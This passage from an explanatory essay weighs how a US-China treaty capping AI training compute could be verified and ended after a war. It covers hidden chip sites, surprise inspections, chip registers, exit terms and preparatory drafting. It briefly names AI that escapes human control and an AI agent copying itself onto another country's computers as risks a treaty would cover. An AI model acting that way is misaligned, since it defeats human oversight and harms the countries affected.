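| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks, and other countries might never find it. The 1963 test ban avoided a similar problem by leaving out underground tests. The equivalent for AI would be a much higher limit, which only large data centres could break. If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations, 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach it, and 10,000 chips would need about four months. Intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing the larger site.

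That solution would soon weaken, because a government could spread the work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, which might cost 30 per cent more than a single large site. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which they think a government could hide.

Training methods also improve quickly. Each year, the amount of calculation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to about a third of the previous year's level. After three years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴. To keep the same models out of reach, the governments would have to lower the limit every year, and eventually sites too small to find could exceed it.

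The test ban did not need such changes, because open-air tests always produced fallout that each side could detect from its own territory. AI training leaves no such trace, so the two sides could not readily monitor a treaty on it in the same way.

### Inspectors from a recent enemy

A war would make several parts of the MIRI draft harder to accept. Scher and colleagues want each country to gather its chips at a limited number of sites, partly so that other countries could disable them if it cheated. That reason would confirm a recent enemy's fear that inspectors' lists were for choosing targets. The draft also lets members sabotage or even bomb an illegal AI project as a last resort, and the others promise not to retaliate. It's hard to imagine Washington and Beijing giving each other that permission after fighting a war.

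The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve every inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. In peacetime, a veto would look like an admission of guilt. After a war, it would be much weaker evidence of cheating, because generals would have innocent reasons to keep a recent enemy out of a military site.

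The draft also relies on insiders to report cheating, and it offers them protection and asylum. Soon after a war, a Chinese engineer who told Americans about hidden chips would look like a spy, and so would an American who told China.

The draft counts a chip broken in the war as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. Suppose a country had a million AI chips before the war and says that bombing destroyed 50,000. If it had hidden a tenth of those intact, it would have 5,000 chips, enough to break the limit in a little over two days. Inspectors wouldn't know how many chips to look for unless they had a register from before the war. If they had one, they could at least compare its serial numbers with the wreckage.

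Finally, inspectors might learn too much. Wilkinson and colleagues believe that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. The MIRI draft would require developers to show inspectors all their code and data for medium-sized training runs. An agreement between recent enemies would have a better chance if it relied on counting chips and limiting connections, even though those checks are less thorough.

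Fear might overcome some of this reluctance. Finke notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, and argues that such fears later made governments accept international inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But that treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow did not agree to inspections of each other's weapons sites until the INF Treaty of 1987. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether two frightened rivals would admit each other's inspectors within five years.

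### A deal to avoid a war

In one of the futures that Scher and Thiergart sketch, the threat of war, rather than a war itself, leads to a limit on AI development with inspections. An American company, working with the US government, builds an AI system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and Beijing fears that the Americans will use the system to build far more powerful ones. China threatens to attack if the work continues. To avoid a war that might turn nuclear, Washington agrees to slow down and lets China check that it has.

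The deal is mostly one-sided. Nearly all the monitoring takes place in the United States, because China has few chips to monitor. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains. Scher and Thiergart call the story plausible but don't predict it. They set it in early 2026, which has passed without any such events.

In this story Beijing can make a valuable offer not to attack. Once a war had started, it could offer only to stop, and it would probably ask for concessions over Taiwan before anything on AI. The threat would also put AI at the centre of the dispute, which an ordinary war over Taiwan might not. China could even make such a threat by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories.

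There are good reasons to doubt that Washington would give in. A president who let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories under threat of attack would face accusations of surrender. Washington might decide that Beijing was bluffing, or agree to slow down but continue in secret. If the threat worked once, Beijing might use it again. The story illustrates that a crisis can put pressure on governments and that a war would remove this pressure, but it is not evidence that either government would behave this way.

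### How an agreement would end

Neither government is likely to accept a permanent limit on a technology that could decide the next war. The terms for leaving would therefore matter almost as much as the limit. The MIRI draft and Finke's proposal differ sharply on them:

| | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
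| Condition for leaving | Give up or disable all large groups of chips and the machines for making them | Extraordinary events |

Finke found that none of the earlier treaties in the review set conditions for when its work would be finished. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Finke would use the first five years to set up an organisation that works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. The organisation's conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

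The four months' notice is based on how long it takes to build a data centre for advanced AI. The fastest builders have done it in about that time, and members would need to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. If a war had stopped Taiwan's chip factories, an outsider would probably have to wait much longer for chips, so a longer notice period would be safe. But the US and China, having just fought each other, might still insist on a short one in case fighting resumed.

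The MIRI draft's condition for leaving addresses the real danger that a country could join, buy chips legally, and then leave with enough of them to race ahead. But nobody could make the United States or China hand over its chips without risking another war. Finke's shorter agreement seems more realistic for recent enemies because each would give up less. Its drawback, which Finke acknowledges, is that AI companies that expected the limit to end would spend the final year preparing to race.

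### What to prepare in peacetime

Leaders have little time to write a treaty after a crisis, so Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing texts that governments could use at short notice. Each text would already contain the main duties and definitions, and negotiators could add optional parts to suit what had happened. Governments could work on a text without promising to sign it and leave the most contentious questions for later. Postponing those questions would make drafting easier, but inspection is one of the most contentious questions for a limit on AI, so the draft could lack the part that two recent enemies would find hardest to write.

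They also want governments to agree in advance on red lines (risks that all of them consider unacceptable) and on how to respond when someone crosses one. For example, the United States and China could agree that if an AI agent from one country copies itself onto computers in the other, the country it came from must report it within an hour and put its engineers in touch with the other country's. To be useful in a war, the red lines would have to cover military systems, which both governments would be least willing to discuss.

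American and Chinese engineers should know each other before a war. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists from several countries, including the United States and China. A war would probably stop these meetings, and anyone who kept writing to colleagues in the enemy country might be arrested. But after the war, each government would still have a few people who knew whom to contact and which ideas the other side had already rejected.

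The test ban was ready in 1963 because the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress had created in 1961, had the job of preparing it. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues propose building on existing safety institutes, which mostly give advice and monitor risks. Governments would give these institutes the money and formal authority to respond to a crisis.

The equipment for inspections would take longest to prepare. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers would need one or two years to develop the secure add-on processor, and about another year to produce enough and fit them to existing chips. If the work began only after a year-long war, it would finish three or four years after the first day of fighting. That would leave one or two years of the five-year period to agree on a limit and bring it into force. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in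 chip controls. Inspectors with cameras could start much sooner, but a recent enemy would be especially reluctant to let them in.

### Could preparation make things worse?

Agreements made in fear may be badly designed. After a war in which drones had killed thousands, governments might rush to restrict drones and ignore the large models that could cause the next disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues see this risk as a reason to prepare, since they expect a crisis to produce rules whether or not anyone has thought them through. But a draft written in peacetime can be wrong too. The MIRI draft assumes that Taiwan would accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities. That assumption may not hold after a war over who governs the island. Drafts would need regular revision, and any agreement would need a quick way to change its limits.

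A more serious worry is that China would sign in order to cheat or catch up. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries had to stop at the same limit, China could reach it within a year, and the American lead in new models would disappear. Scher and colleagues list losing that lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Their draft would also usually let members sell each other AI chips, which would undo much of the American policy of keeping advanced chips from China.

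Under the draft, China could buy the machines for making AI chips only with American consent, inspectors would monitor any large group of chips it bought, and American companies could keep using the models they already had. These protections would make it harder for China to catch up unnoticed, but the critics are probably right that they would not stop it from leaving the agreement with the chips it had bought.

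Chinese officials have the opposite suspicion, that American proposals to limit AI are a trap. They could point to the same draft, which would give Washington a veto over the machines China most wants and a list of where China's chips are. Both suspicions can be reasonable, since one treaty could help China catch up in models and also keep it dependent on foreign machines. A first agreement might avoid most of these problems by covering only the largest data centres, which both governments can already find by satellite. Neither government would reveal much, and each could check whether the other's register was honest before offering more.

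Preparing for a crisis could also become an excuse to wait for one. Officials might hold back a good draft because they expected nobody to sign it yet. American and British negotiators instead presented their draft of the test ban, though Moscow at first rejected it. The best things to prepare are those worth having even without a war, such as clear definitions, routine reports and a register of large data centres. These might help an agreement more in peacetime, when negotiators could use them without first repairing what a war had damaged.
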